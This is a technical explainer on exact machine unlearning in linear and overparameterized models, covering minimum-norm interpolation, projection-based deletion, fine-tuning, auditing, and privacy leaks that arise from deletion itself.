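# Exact Machine Unlearning by Minimal Parameter Change in Models That Fit All Their Data

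## Models that fit every example, and what it means to forget some

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its examples. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) give privacy law and training data later found to be mislabeled or biased as two reasons to do this. Under Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a person can require an organization to erase their personal data, for example after withdrawing the consent the organization relied on. People exercise this right more often than most other data protection rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A developer may also find that some labels were wrong, or that an attacker planted examples to distort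 the model (data poisoning), and want to remove the effect of those examples.

Deleting a record from a database is routine, but a trained model holds only numbers that all the training examples shaped together, so it has no entry to delete. The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Models in the dark*, a survey of erasure in machine learning, that full retraining is widely seen as the best way to comply with the GDPR, but that it is disputed whether anyone can demand it. France's data protection authority holds that the very high cost may justify a refusal, while some legal scholars think Article 17 is a sufficient basis for the demand. Unlearning methods aim to produce the same result as retraining, or something close to it, with less computation.

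### Parameters, loss and gradient

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Collected into one list, or vector, they carry the symbol θ, and f(θ, x) stands for the output that the model computes from an input x. The simplest case is the linear model, which multiplies each entry of the input by its own parameter and adds up the results:

f(θ, x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₘxₘ.

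A training example pairs an input x with a label y, the output the model should give. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In linear regression it is usually the average squared error. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some θ and repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent uses only one example, or a few, at each step. The trained parameters, θ*, are those reached at the end of training on the full training set D.

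A deletion request splits D into the forget set D_f, which contains the examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set D_r, which contains the rest.

### What "exact" usually means

Most of the literature judges unlearning against the retrained model, which the original training procedure returns when run from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning is exact in this usual sense if it gives the same result as retraining. Because training often involves chance (random starting values, a random order of examples), *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) requires the unlearned parameters to have the same distribution as the retrained ones, for every training set and every forget set.

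The best-known way to meet that condition is to prepare for deletion before training. In the scheme that Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), the developer splits the data into disjoint shards, trains a model on each shard independently, and combines the models' outputs. If the examples to be deleted are all in one shard, only that shard's model needs retraining. This works only if the developer trained the model this way from the start. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that exact methods typically need a particular training procedure, and so do not apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers train once and then adapt.

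Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap: the unlearned model only has to come close to the retrained one by some chosen measure, and many methods rest their claim to closeness on experiments. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the gap stays within a stated bound. A common form of the bound uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires for every set A of possible models that

P(unlearned model is in A) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in A) + δ,

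and likewise with the two models exchanged. At ε = δ = 0 the two distributions coincide, which is exact unlearning again. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, built an early mechanism of this kind for linear classifiers. The labels are not quite settled. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) lists certified methods as a class of their own, while Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, count them as approximate.

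A chatbot that only refuses to discuss the deleted material satisfies none of these definitions. Yoon and colleagues would call this suppression or refusal, because nobody has compared the chatbot with a model that never had the data. That model might well give a partly correct answer where the chatbot gives none.

Block and colleagues use "exact" in their own sense. They define a target model by a formula, roughly the simplest model that fits the retain set, and call a method exact if it reaches this target, whether or not the original training procedure would have ended there. The two senses agree in some cases but not in others, so it helps to check which target an author means.

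### More parameters than the data can pin down

Small models don't need a new unlearning target, because the loss on the retain set D_r already supplies one. If a model has too few parameters to fit all its data, the training loss typically has a single lowest point, and the lowest point of the loss on D_r is the natural choice for what the model would have been without D_f. Certified methods often build on this. Allouah and colleagues, for instance, assume that the loss on the retained data has one global minimizer, and their proof uses it as the fixed point near which both the unlearned and the retrained model must end up.

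*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, organizes the subject around interpolation and overparameterization. Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly, noise included, so that the model's output equals the label on every example. Overparameterization means having enough parameters to make this possible, and there is then generally a continuum of parameter settings that fit the data exactly. In a linear model, for example, n examples give n equations in m unknown parameters. When m is larger than n and the equations do not contradict each other, they have infinitely many solutions.

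Belkin collects the evidence that models with zero training error, which statisticians long distrusted, often predict new data very well. But of the many linear functions that fit a given data set perfectly, most predict poorly. Every interpolating model has zero training loss, so the data alone cannot separate the good ones from the bad. In practice, the training algorithm and its starting point determine which one is found.

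The trained parameters θ* fit every example in D, including those in D_r, so they already minimize the loss on the retain set before any examples are removed. The gradient of that loss at θ* is therefore zero, and continuing gradient descent on the retained examples can't unlearn anything because it would leave the model unchanged.

### One equation in two unknowns

A small example shows the geometry that the rest of the subject relies on. Take a linear model with two parameters and a single training example, with input (1, 2) and label 1. The model interpolates when

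θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses the same equation. The equation's solutions form a straight line in the plane. The points (1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (3, −1) all lie on it, and each is a perfect fit.

The Euclidean norm of a vector θ, written ‖θ‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The three solutions just named have norms 1, 0.5 and about 3.16. The point on the line nearest the origin is (1/5, 2/5), with norm about 0.447. It is called the minimum-norm interpolator because it is the shortest parameter vector that fits the data.

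Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The solution line runs in the direction (2, −1), which is orthogonal to the input (1, 2) because 2·1 + (−1)·2 = 0. In any linear model, a step that leaves the output on an input unchanged is orthogonal to that input.

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling them and adding the results. With the single input (1, 2), the span is the line through the origin containing all multiples of (1, 2). The minimum-norm interpolator lies on this line and equals one fifth of the input. Projecting a vector onto a span means replacing it with the nearest point in the span, which removes the part of the vector orthogonal to the span. Projecting either (1, 0) or (3, −1) onto the multiples of (1, 2) gives (1/5, 2/5). Every interpolating vector is the minimum-norm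 interpolator plus some multiple of (2, −1), and the example does not determine which multiple. In a linear model, this fact later makes it possible to delete data by projection.

### Where gradient descent from zero ends

Suppose we train the small model by gradient descent from θ = (0, 0), with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is the error times the input, (θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1)·(1, 2). The output starts at 0, so the error is −1, and a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters to (0.1, 0.2), where the output is 0.5. The next step moves them to (0.15, 0.3), where the output is 0.75. Each step halves the error, and the parameters approach (0.2, 0.4), the minimum-norm interpolator, even though the loss has no term penalizing a large norm. This happens because every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the parameters stay on the line of those multiples, which meets the solution line at one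 point.

The argument is the same for any number of examples and parameters. Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, so that interpolation reads Xθ = y. The average squared error then has the gradient

(2/n) Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

The vector Xθ − y lists the errors, and multiplying it by Xᵀ sums the inputs, each weighted by its error. The gradient therefore lies in the span of the inputs for every θ. The starting point 0 is also in that span, and each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so every iterate stays in the span. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, concludes from this that training on n examples searches a space of at most n dimensions, however many parameters the model has.

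Suppose the iterates converge to some θ̂. A span contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it, so θ̂ is also in the span. The gradient at θ̂ is zero, and because the loss is convex, any point with zero gradient minimizes it. If the equations have a solution, the minimum error is zero, so θ̂ interpolates the data.

It remains to see that θ̂ is the shortest interpolator. Let θ′ be any other one, and write z = θ′ − θ̂. Both vectors give the same output on every training input, so z·x = 0 for each input x, and z is orthogonal to the whole span. Since θ̂ lies in the span, Pythagoras' theorem gives

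‖θ′‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖z‖²,

and θ′ is longer than θ̂ unless z = 0. The same equation shows that there is only one minimum-norm interpolator. When the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, it has the closed form θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. In the small example XXᵀ is 5 and the formula returns (1, 2)/5.

The argument here assumes convergence, which is a mild assumption. Zhao shows that in the continuous-time version of gradient descent the errors decay exponentially. For stochastic gradient descent, *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves convergence whenever the step size is at most 1/‖x‖² for every input x. Ridge regression can also lead to the same solution. It adds a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the parameters to the loss, which makes the norm smaller but the fit imperfect. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm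 interpolator.

Suppose the small model's training set had included a second example, with input (1, 0) and label 1. Only θ* = (1, 0) fits both examples, and gradient descent from zero would find it. If someone then asks for the second example to be deleted, the trained parameters still fit the first perfectly, so minimizing the retain-set loss would not change them. Yet the model still outputs the deleted example's label, 1, when given its input. Retraining from zero on the first example alone gives (0.2, 0.4), which lowers that output to 0.2. Block and colleagues show more generally that the trained parameters lie in the span of all the inputs, including the forgotten ones, and so carry information about them.

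Starting from zero matters here. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) stresses that gradient descent never changes the part of the starting vector that is orthogonal to the inputs. Gradient descent therefore ends at the interpolator nearest to its start. If the one-example model starts at (2, −1), where the output is also 0, it ends at (2.2, −0.6), which fits the example perfectly but has about five times the minimum norm.

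The way the parameters enter the model matters just as much. Zhao considers the same equation with each θᵢ written as the square of a new parameter uᵢ, and runs gradient descent on the uᵢ from a small positive start, equal in all coordinates. The set of perfect fits with nonnegative entries is unchanged, but small coordinates now move slowly. As the start shrinks toward zero, the endpoint tends to (0, 1/2), the nonnegative solution whose entries have the smallest sum, instead of (1/5, 2/5). By contrast, when linear regression is trained directly from zero, the retrained model is the minimum-norm interpolator of the retain set, which is therefore also the result of exact unlearning in the usual sense. A network with several layers multiplies its parameters together, so the retrained model is no longer guaranteed to be the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

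## Choosing the target: the nearest model, the simplest model or the retrained model

Suppose the only aim is to change the trained parameters as little as possible while keeping a perfect fit on the retain set. Write Δ for the parameter change, the vector that one adds to θ* to get the unlearned model. The task is then

minimize ‖Δ‖ subject to f(θ* + Δ, x) = y for every example (x, y) in D_r.

The smallest change that keeps the fit to the retained data is Δ = 0. The trained parameters already fit every retained example, so solving this problem returns the original model.

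Gradient ascent, a common method, takes steps that raise the loss on the forgotten examples. It cannot move θ* by itself, because θ* fits those examples perfectly too, so the gradient of their loss is also zero. Block and colleagues prove more generally that if a method updates θ* by any combination of the two loss gradients, each possibly rescaled by a matrix, plus random noise with mean zero, only the noise remains. Real training usually stops slightly short of a perfect fit, which leaves small gradients, so repeated ascent does eventually move the model.

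The problem therefore needs a further condition that defines removal. One option is to find the model nearest to θ* that fits the retain set and meets a removal condition, such as a lower bound on the loss on the forgotten examples. Block and colleagues instead look for the simplest model that fits the retain set, as measured by a complexity measure R. The traditional target is the retrained model.

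### The nearest model that meets a removal condition

*GRIN+* (2026), a method for medical data in which some classes are rare, expresses the nearest-model target as an optimization problem. With L_f and L_r for the losses on the forget and retain sets, it reads

minimize ‖Δ‖² subject to L_f(θ* + Δ) − L_f(θ*) ≥ a and L_r(θ* + Δ) − L_r(θ*) ≤ b.

The developer picks a, the smallest rise in the forget loss that counts as forgetting, and b, the largest acceptable rise in the retain loss. If θ* interpolates and b is zero, the new model must also fit D_r perfectly. *SAUL* (2026) similarly requires the forget loss to be at least some α, but it minimizes the retain loss rather than a distance. In an overparameterized model, many parameter settings can meet that requirement with zero retain loss, so the objective does not determine which one to choose.

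The threshold is hard to choose. The natural value is the retrained model's loss on the forgotten examples, which is unknown without retraining and may well be close to zero. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a forget set of two circles and a star. The retain set still has several circles but fewer stars, so a model retrained on it classifies the forgotten circles correctly and gets only the star wrong. A threshold that forces errors on the circles would produce a model unlike any that retraining gives, and those errors could show which examples the developer deleted.

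The nearest model is also not always unique. In the earlier two-parameter example, θ* is (1, 0) and the perfect fits to the retained example form a line. The squared error on the deleted example grows equally fast in both directions along that line, so for any threshold there are two nearest models, and only one of them is on the same side of θ* as the retrained model.

Influence functions are an older technique intended to approximate retraining, but in neural networks they approximate a model near θ* instead. They estimate how the trained parameters would change if the developer left out one example, using a quadratic approximation of the loss near θ*. The estimates should agree well with retraining when the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022)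 reports that the agreement is often poor for neural networks, and that the estimates come much closer to what the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function. To get this, one raises the loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to the original model's parameters and outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points to a reason for the mismatch with retraining, which is that the removal has no unique effect to estimate if the loss is flat in some direction.

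### Why a perfect fit on the retain set is not enough

Block and colleagues keep the removal condition because without it any model that fits the retain set perfectly would qualify, including θ*, which can carry information about the forgotten data. The argument for dropping the condition is that training on D_r alone could presumably have found any such model.

Their example is linear regression trained by gradient descent from zero, with linearly independent inputs. In this case, θ* is a linear combination of all the inputs, including the forgotten ones, while the retrained model lies in the retained span S_r, the set of all linear combinations of the retained inputs.

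To see what leaks, suppose the forget set is a single example with input x_f, and let a_f be the multiple of x_f in θ*. Write P for projection onto S_r. Subtracting from θ* its own projection cancels every retained input and leaves

θ* − P(θ*) = a_f · (x_f − P(x_f)).

Anyone who has the parameters and the retained inputs can compute the left side. The right side is a multiple of the part of the deleted input that the retained inputs cannot reproduce. An observer learns little from this when there are two parameters and one retained input, because only one direction is orthogonal to S_r. With a thousand parameters and a hundred retained inputs, the orthogonal space has 900 dimensions, and the calculation identifies the direction of that part within it.

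Block and colleagues conclude that θ* necessarily leaks information about the forgotten examples. This is slightly too strong, because if the minimum-norm interpolator of the retain set predicts the deleted label exactly, a_f is zero and deletion changes nothing. With noisy labels, such an exact prediction will almost never occur.

### The simplest model that fits the retain set

Block and colleagues define their target on two levels:

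θ_r* ∈ argmin R(θ) over all θ ∈ argmin J(θ′; D_r).

Here J(θ′; D_r) is the average loss on the retain set for parameters θ′, and argmin is the set of points that minimize a quantity. The inner level finds every parameter setting that minimizes the retain loss, and the outer level selects the one with the smallest R. When a model has too few parameters to fit its data, typically only one setting minimizes the retain loss, so R has no effect and the definition agrees with the older one.

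If the model can fit the retain set perfectly, and a perfect fit always minimizes the loss, interpolation becomes a hard constraint:

θ_r* ∈ argmin R(θ) subject to f(θ, x) = y for every (x, y) in D_r.

Squared error satisfies the condition on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, doesn't fit the condition as well because it typically approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. For R, Block and colleagues consider the norm of θ, the norm of a linear network's effective linear predictor (the single vector to which its layers multiply out) and the number of neurons in use. They note that solving this problem from scratch would be equivalent to retraining. They save work by starting at θ*, which already satisfies all the constraints.

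The definition does not require a small Δ. In a linear model with R(θ) = ‖θ‖, however, the simplest model is also a nearest model. It is the projection of θ* onto the retained span S_r, and so the closest point to θ* that meets the removal condition, which here is that the parameters lie in S_r. This condition needs no loss threshold, and the projection removes exactly the leaking vector a_f · (x_f − P(x_f)).

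When R has a unique minimizer among the perfect fits, D_r and R determine the target, so neither the starting point of training nor the forgotten data can affect it. In a linear model, anyone who holds the retain set can also check the target easily, because only one parameter vector both fits that set and lies in the span of its inputs.

All of this depends on the solution being unique. In a linear network, many different sets of layers multiply out to the same predictor, so minimizing the predictor's norm determines the outputs but not the weights in each layer. For two-layer networks, Block and colleagues let R count the active neurons, and their method leaves the first layer at its trained values. They acknowledge that the features this layer computes still reflect all of D. To address this, they set the first-layer weights of unused neurons to zero and write that the network then "reveals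 no trace" of training on the larger dataset. This claim goes further than the proof, because the neurons still in use keep weights that came from training on all of D.

Block and colleagues also argue that the simplest interpolating model often predicts new data best. Whether it does depends on how well R suits the data. If only a few entries of the input matter, for example, a small sum of absolute parameter values is usually a better guide to accuracy than a small Euclidean norm.

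A more basic objection is that the developer chooses R, and ordinary training may not minimize it. Outside special cases such as linear regression initialized at zero, the original training procedure might never produce the simplest model.

Whether the simplest model is an acceptable target depends on the definition of unlearning. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a definition of certified unlearning that compares the unlearned model with the output of a reference algorithm run on D_r. The reference algorithm need not be the original training procedure, so it can be one that finds the interpolator with the smallest R. If that minimizer is unique, a method that reaches it satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0. But a method that returns the same untrained model for every request also satisfies it. The definition doesn't require the reference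 algorithm to produce a good model, so the case for the simplest-model target depends on the choice of R.

### Whether a method can match retraining

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified forget set, and want developers to test claims of unlearning against explicit retraining or a clearly stated proxy. Recent results differ on whether any method short of retraining can pass that test, largely because they concern different models and different access to the data.

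For some models an exact match is possible. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers whose features do not depend on the training data, and fitted only the last linear layer, by ridge regression. Its weights have the formula

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B,

where G and B are sums with one term for each training example. To delete an example, one subtracts its terms and solves again. Because λ is positive, the solution is unique even if the parameters outnumber the examples, and the problem of choosing among perfect fits does not arise.

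The discrete choices in the pipeline are harder to handle. The developer picks λ by its score on validation data, and the model assigns labels to unlabelled images and then trains on them. A deletion can change either choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound how far a deletion can move any score, and recheck only the choices whose lead over the runner-up is within that bound. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result matched retraining every time, up to rounding error. However, accuracy was only 49% with hand-designed features on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Features from a pretrained network raised it to 98%, but the guarantee then does not cover the data used to train that network.

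Randomness in training creates a different obstacle for deterministic unlearning methods. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) count a method as successful only if no efficient adversary can distinguish its output from a model retrained without the forget set. A deterministic method returns one fixed model for a given input, so it fails this test when retraining gives a different model for each random seed. The simplest-model target has this problem when it is a unique minimum-norm interpolator, because an adversary who sees the parameters can tell that model apart from the varied results of retraining a randomly initialized network. Brimhall and colleagues also tested four published unlearning methods on an image classifier and could distinguish the results of each from retraining.

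Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a limit on methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set. They train an overparameterized linear model on two datasets, A and B, one after the other. A ridge penalty pulls the second stage toward the result of the first, so the order matters and the parameters θ_AB and θ_BA differ. Both models then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent. If the rows of X_U are the forgotten inputs and η is the step size, the difference between the models after t steps is

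(I + (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U)ᵗ (θ_AB − θ_BA).

The part of the difference between the two models that lies in the span of the forgotten inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays constant. After enough steps, their predictions are too far apart for both to be close to a single retrained model's.

Even if each training order has its own retrained model as the target, at least one unlearned model must eventually miss its target, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. The proof requires enough ascent steps, though, and practitioners usually stop early to avoid ruining the model. Yu and colleagues therefore ran short unlearning experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on the same four datasets in four different orders. The drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by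 more than 20% between orders. Forgetting was slowest when the data to be forgotten came last in training.

Yu and colleagues' theorem excludes methods that use information from the retain set, so it does not apply to Block and colleagues' method, which uses the model's gradients on retained examples. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) helps explain why that information is valuable. Its lower bounds show that a method given only the trained model and the deletion request can match retraining only if the trained model has memorized enough to reconstruct the retrained one.

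### Whether anyone can verify it

Even a perfect method might be impossible to verify from the model it returns. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same stored parameters. If both D and D_r can produce a given model, an auditor cannot tell from its parameters which one the owner used. The paper therefore argues for defining unlearning by the algorithm the owner ran rather than the parameters it produced. A training log may not be enough either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* describes how an owner could supply a complete history of parameter updates that appears to exclude a person's data, although training on that data gave the same updates. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) starts from the same problem, that an owner can often construct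 an alternative dataset that gives a similar model, but finds that such forgery has limits, so false claims of unlearning are detectable in principle.

The simplest-model target avoids part of this difficulty. If D_r and R uniquely determine the parameters, the parameters contain no information beyond D_r and R, so it does not matter which data the owner used to compute them. But checking that a model meets this target requires both the parameters and the retain set, and a person who has asked for deletion will rarely have either.

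Outsiders can usually see only a model's outputs, which cannot prove that data are gone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, for any model, one can build a second model that gives identical outputs on every input but also holds all the features of the original network in its hidden layer. The weights from those features to the output are zero, so no score computed from outputs can detect them.

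An auditor can still use a model's outputs to disprove a claim of unlearning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues divide the candidate examples into batches, train on a random half of the batches together with the retain set, and apply the unlearning method to that half. An auditor then guesses from the unlearned model which batches were in the training data. After perfect unlearning, the auditor can do no better than chance. More correct guesses give a higher lower bound on the method's true ε. Methods with a proven guarantee gave very small lower bounds. Gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and other heuristics often gave bounds above 50, and ε = 50 lets probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10²¹. A small bound doesn't prove that the true ε is small, because a better auditor might find a larger bound.

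Some researchers prefer a property that people can check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that comparison with retraining relies on a counterfactual that no one can verify, and proposes a condition that an auditor can test from outputs. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) starts from the usual goals of forgetting, retained performance and resistance to attacks that infer who was in the training data, and adds a fourth, giving the user evidence of deletion. None of the eleven methods it tested achieved all four. A signal that proves deletion could also reveal whose data the model once contained, so the paper proposes showing the signal to internal auditors and hiding it from outside users.

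### Whether retraining is the right standard

Triantafillou and colleagues think the field has confused two goals. They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior. For unlearning in this sense, the right comparison is a model trained without any example of the behavior, including examples outside the forget set. In these terms, the retrained model and the simplest model are both targets for untraining. Either can suit a person who wants their records removed, but neither suits a developer who has a few samples of toxic text and wants the model to stop producing toxic text in general.

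*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* rejects the retrained model as a standard. In one of its examples, an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures still draws SpongeBob, although its training data contained no pictures of the character, so deleting data would not solve the problem. The paper also shows that nearness in parameters is a poor guide to similarity in behavior. Flipping the signs of some first-layer weights, which changed the parameters by at most 2% of their norm, lowered one standard image classifier's accuracy by about 20% and another's by about 82%. The paper therefore argues for limiting outputs directly, for example by guaranteeing that a system reveals a user's private information with probability at most 1%.

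The point about small parameter changes counts only against approximate methods, because equal parameters give equal outputs, but the SpongeBob example does apply to exact methods. However, data-protection rights mainly concern the processing of personal data, and the paper concedes that limiting outputs may not satisfy them. A target that depends on D_r alone still seems the better fit for a deletion request under the GDPR.

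Exact deletion does not guarantee privacy, though. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published sum. If Alice withdraws her number and the curator publishes the new sum, anyone can subtract it from the old one to find her number. Similarly, in linear regression, after exact deletion of one example, the old parameters minus the new ones equal a_f · (x_f − P(x_f)), the same vector that leaked from θ* before. An observer who kept the old model can now compute it without the retained inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this kind of leak in their ridge models with an attack that tries to identify deleted examples. The attack did no better than chance with the new model alone, but with both models and a single deletion it scored 0.9998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

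Deleting one person's data can also expose other people's. Suppose a curator publishes the median of an odd number of values, and Alice's value is above it. When she withdraws, the published median (now the lower of the two middle values) drops to someone else's value. For a specially constructed task, Cohen and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls a few data points and requests their deletion one at a time can reconstruct almost the entire dataset from the successive retrained results. Without deletions, an algorithm can solve the same task under differential privacy, which formally limits how much its output depends on any one person's data. The attack works under every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, so reaching the retrained model faster does not prevent it.

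## Computing the change exactly in a linear model

Block and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, projecting the trained parameters θ* onto the retained span S_r gives the minimum-norm interpolator of the retain set. Their proof assumes very little about how θ* was obtained.

### From two conditions to one change

A change Δ preserves the fit to a retained example if and only if it is orthogonal to that example's input. The admissible changes are therefore the vectors orthogonal to all of S_r.

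For models in general, Block and colleagues require Δ to be orthogonal to the gradient of the model's output on each retained example. This linearized constraint usually keeps the outputs fixed only to first order. In a linear model, the gradient of θ·x with respect to θ is x, so the linearized constraint is the same as the original one. A linear model therefore doesn't need the extra penalty that networks need to keep Δ within the region where the approximation holds.

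It remains to find the admissible Δ that makes θ* + Δ shortest. Write P for projection onto S_r, and split θ* into P(θ*) and the rest, q = θ* − P(θ*), which is orthogonal to S_r. Since Δ is orthogonal to S_r too, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ* + Δ‖² = ‖P(θ*)‖² + ‖q + Δ‖².

No admissible Δ affects the first term, and the second is zero only when Δ = −q. The solution is

Δ = −(θ* − P(θ*)), with new parameters θ* + Δ = P(θ*).

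Two conditions determine this answer: Δ is orthogonal to S_r, and θ* + Δ lies in S_r. If two changes met both conditions, their difference would lie in S_r and be orthogonal to it, so it would be zero. Exactly one change therefore meets both conditions, and it is the smallest.

The argument requires only that θ* fits the retained examples. It doesn't matter whether θ* has minimum norm or which algorithm found it. The calculation doesn't need the retained labels, because θ* already reproduces them. The projection preserves the outputs of θ* on the retained inputs, so if training stopped before a perfect fit, it preserves the errors too. Those errors can depend on the forgotten examples, so the result only approximates the target.

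In their conference slides, Block and colleagues note that the linearized problem gives exact unlearning in linear models for any complexity measure R, because the linearized constraint is exact in those models. The projection formula, however, applies only when R is the Euclidean norm. If R is the sum of absolute parameter values, finding the target generally requires linear programming.

### An example with three parameters

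Suppose the retained example has input (1, 0, 0) and label 2, and the example to forget has input (1, 1, 0) and label 3. Gradient descent from zero on both examples ends at θ* = (2, 1, 0), which gives the outputs 2 and 3.

The retained input spans the first coordinate axis, so projecting onto that axis keeps the first parameter and sets the others to zero. The change is Δ = (0, −1, 0) and the new model is (2, 0, 0). Its output on the retained input is still 2, and its output on the forgotten input falls from 3 to 2. Retraining from zero on the retained example gives the same parameters.

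The output on the forgotten input falls only from 3 to 2, because that input has the same first entry as the retained one. The retained example accounts for the remaining 2.

If we instead retain (1, 1, 0) and forget (1, 0, 0), S_r consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 0). Projecting θ* onto it gives (1.5, 1.5, 0). The output on the retained input remains 3, while the output on the forgotten one falls from 2 to 1.5. This deletion raises one parameter and lowers another, so deletion does not always set parameters to zero.

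### Why fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged

A common shortcut is fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train θ* on only the retained examples. Since θ* already fits those examples, the parameters in the three-parameter example stay at (2, 1, 0), and the model still outputs 3 on the forgotten input.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, analyze fine-tuning in overparameterized linear regression with noise-free labels. They prove that the fine-tuned model has zero loss on the forget set whether or not the forgotten and retained inputs share features (entries that are nonzero in both). But when they share no features, the retrained model outputs 0 on every forgotten input, so its loss there is the average squared label.

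The same pattern appears in their experiments on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. After they removed one class of CIFAR-10 from the training data, the retrained network misclassified every image of that class, but the fine-tuned network misclassified only about 8%. Fine-tuning took 2.5 minutes and retraining took 82. When the forget set was a random selection of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the retrained network misclassified 24.75% of them and the fine-tuned network misclassified 0.11%. The theorem does not cover these networks, but it explains why fine-tuning changes a model so little when it already fits the retained images.

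As a remedy, Ding and colleagues set some parameters to zero before fine-tuning, which they call masking. In the linear model, they zero the parameters for features that only the forgotten inputs use. When the forgotten and retained inputs share no features, the masked model has the same losses as the retrained one. When they share some, also zeroing the parameters for shared features damages the fit to the retained data, so they recommend keeping those parameters.

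Masking is also a projection, but onto all the coordinates that the retained inputs use, a space often larger than S_r. In the original three-parameter example the two spaces are the same, and masking gives the correct (2, 0, 0). In the reversed example the retained input (1, 1, 0) uses both relevant coordinates, so masking changes nothing and the output on the forgotten input stays at 2 instead of falling to 1.5. Ding and colleagues regard the remaining difference from retraining as negligible under their assumptions, but in this small example, which satisfies the linear model, the difference is a quarter of the deleted label.

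### When training did not start at zero

Suppose the trained parameters are θ* = (2, 1, 1). They fit both examples, since the third coordinate of both inputs is zero. The minimum-norm target is still (2, 0, 0), but the retrained model now depends on where training began.

| Start of training | After training on both examples | After training on the retained example only | Output of the retrained model on the forgotten input |
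|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |

The last two rows have the same θ* but different retrained models, which give different outputs on the forgotten input. No method that uses only θ* and the data can match retraining in both cases. θ* retains the third coordinate of the starting parameters, because training never changed it, but fitting the forgotten example overwrote the second. Retraining would have left that second coordinate unchanged.

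A developer who has kept the starting parameters θ₀ can recover the retrained model. Gradient descent only adds combinations of the training inputs to the start, so training on the retain set ends at θ₀ + s for some s in S_r. Both this model and θ* fit the retained examples, so their difference, θ* − θ₀ − s, is orthogonal to S_r. That makes s the projection of θ* − θ₀ onto S_r, and

retrained model = θ₀ + P(θ* − θ₀).

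For θ₀ = (0, 0.5, 1), the difference θ* − θ₀ is (2, 0.5, 0). Its projection is (2, 0, 0), and adding θ₀ back gives (2, 0.5, 1), as in the table. The developer projects the change in parameters during training instead of the parameters themselves. When θ₀ = 0, the formula reduces to P(θ*). In general, the retrained model and the minimum-norm target differ by θ₀ − P(θ₀), the part of θ₀ outside S_r.

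If the start was random, that part is noise, and discarding it loses nothing useful. But if the start came from earlier training on other data, that part may hold useful knowledge, which the minimum-norm target erases along with the influence of the forgotten examples. With θ* = (2, 1, 1), for instance, the output on the input (0, 0, 1) drops from 1 to 0, although neither training example affected it. The formula with θ₀ therefore seems better when the start is a pretrained model, provided the forgotten data was not used in pretraining.

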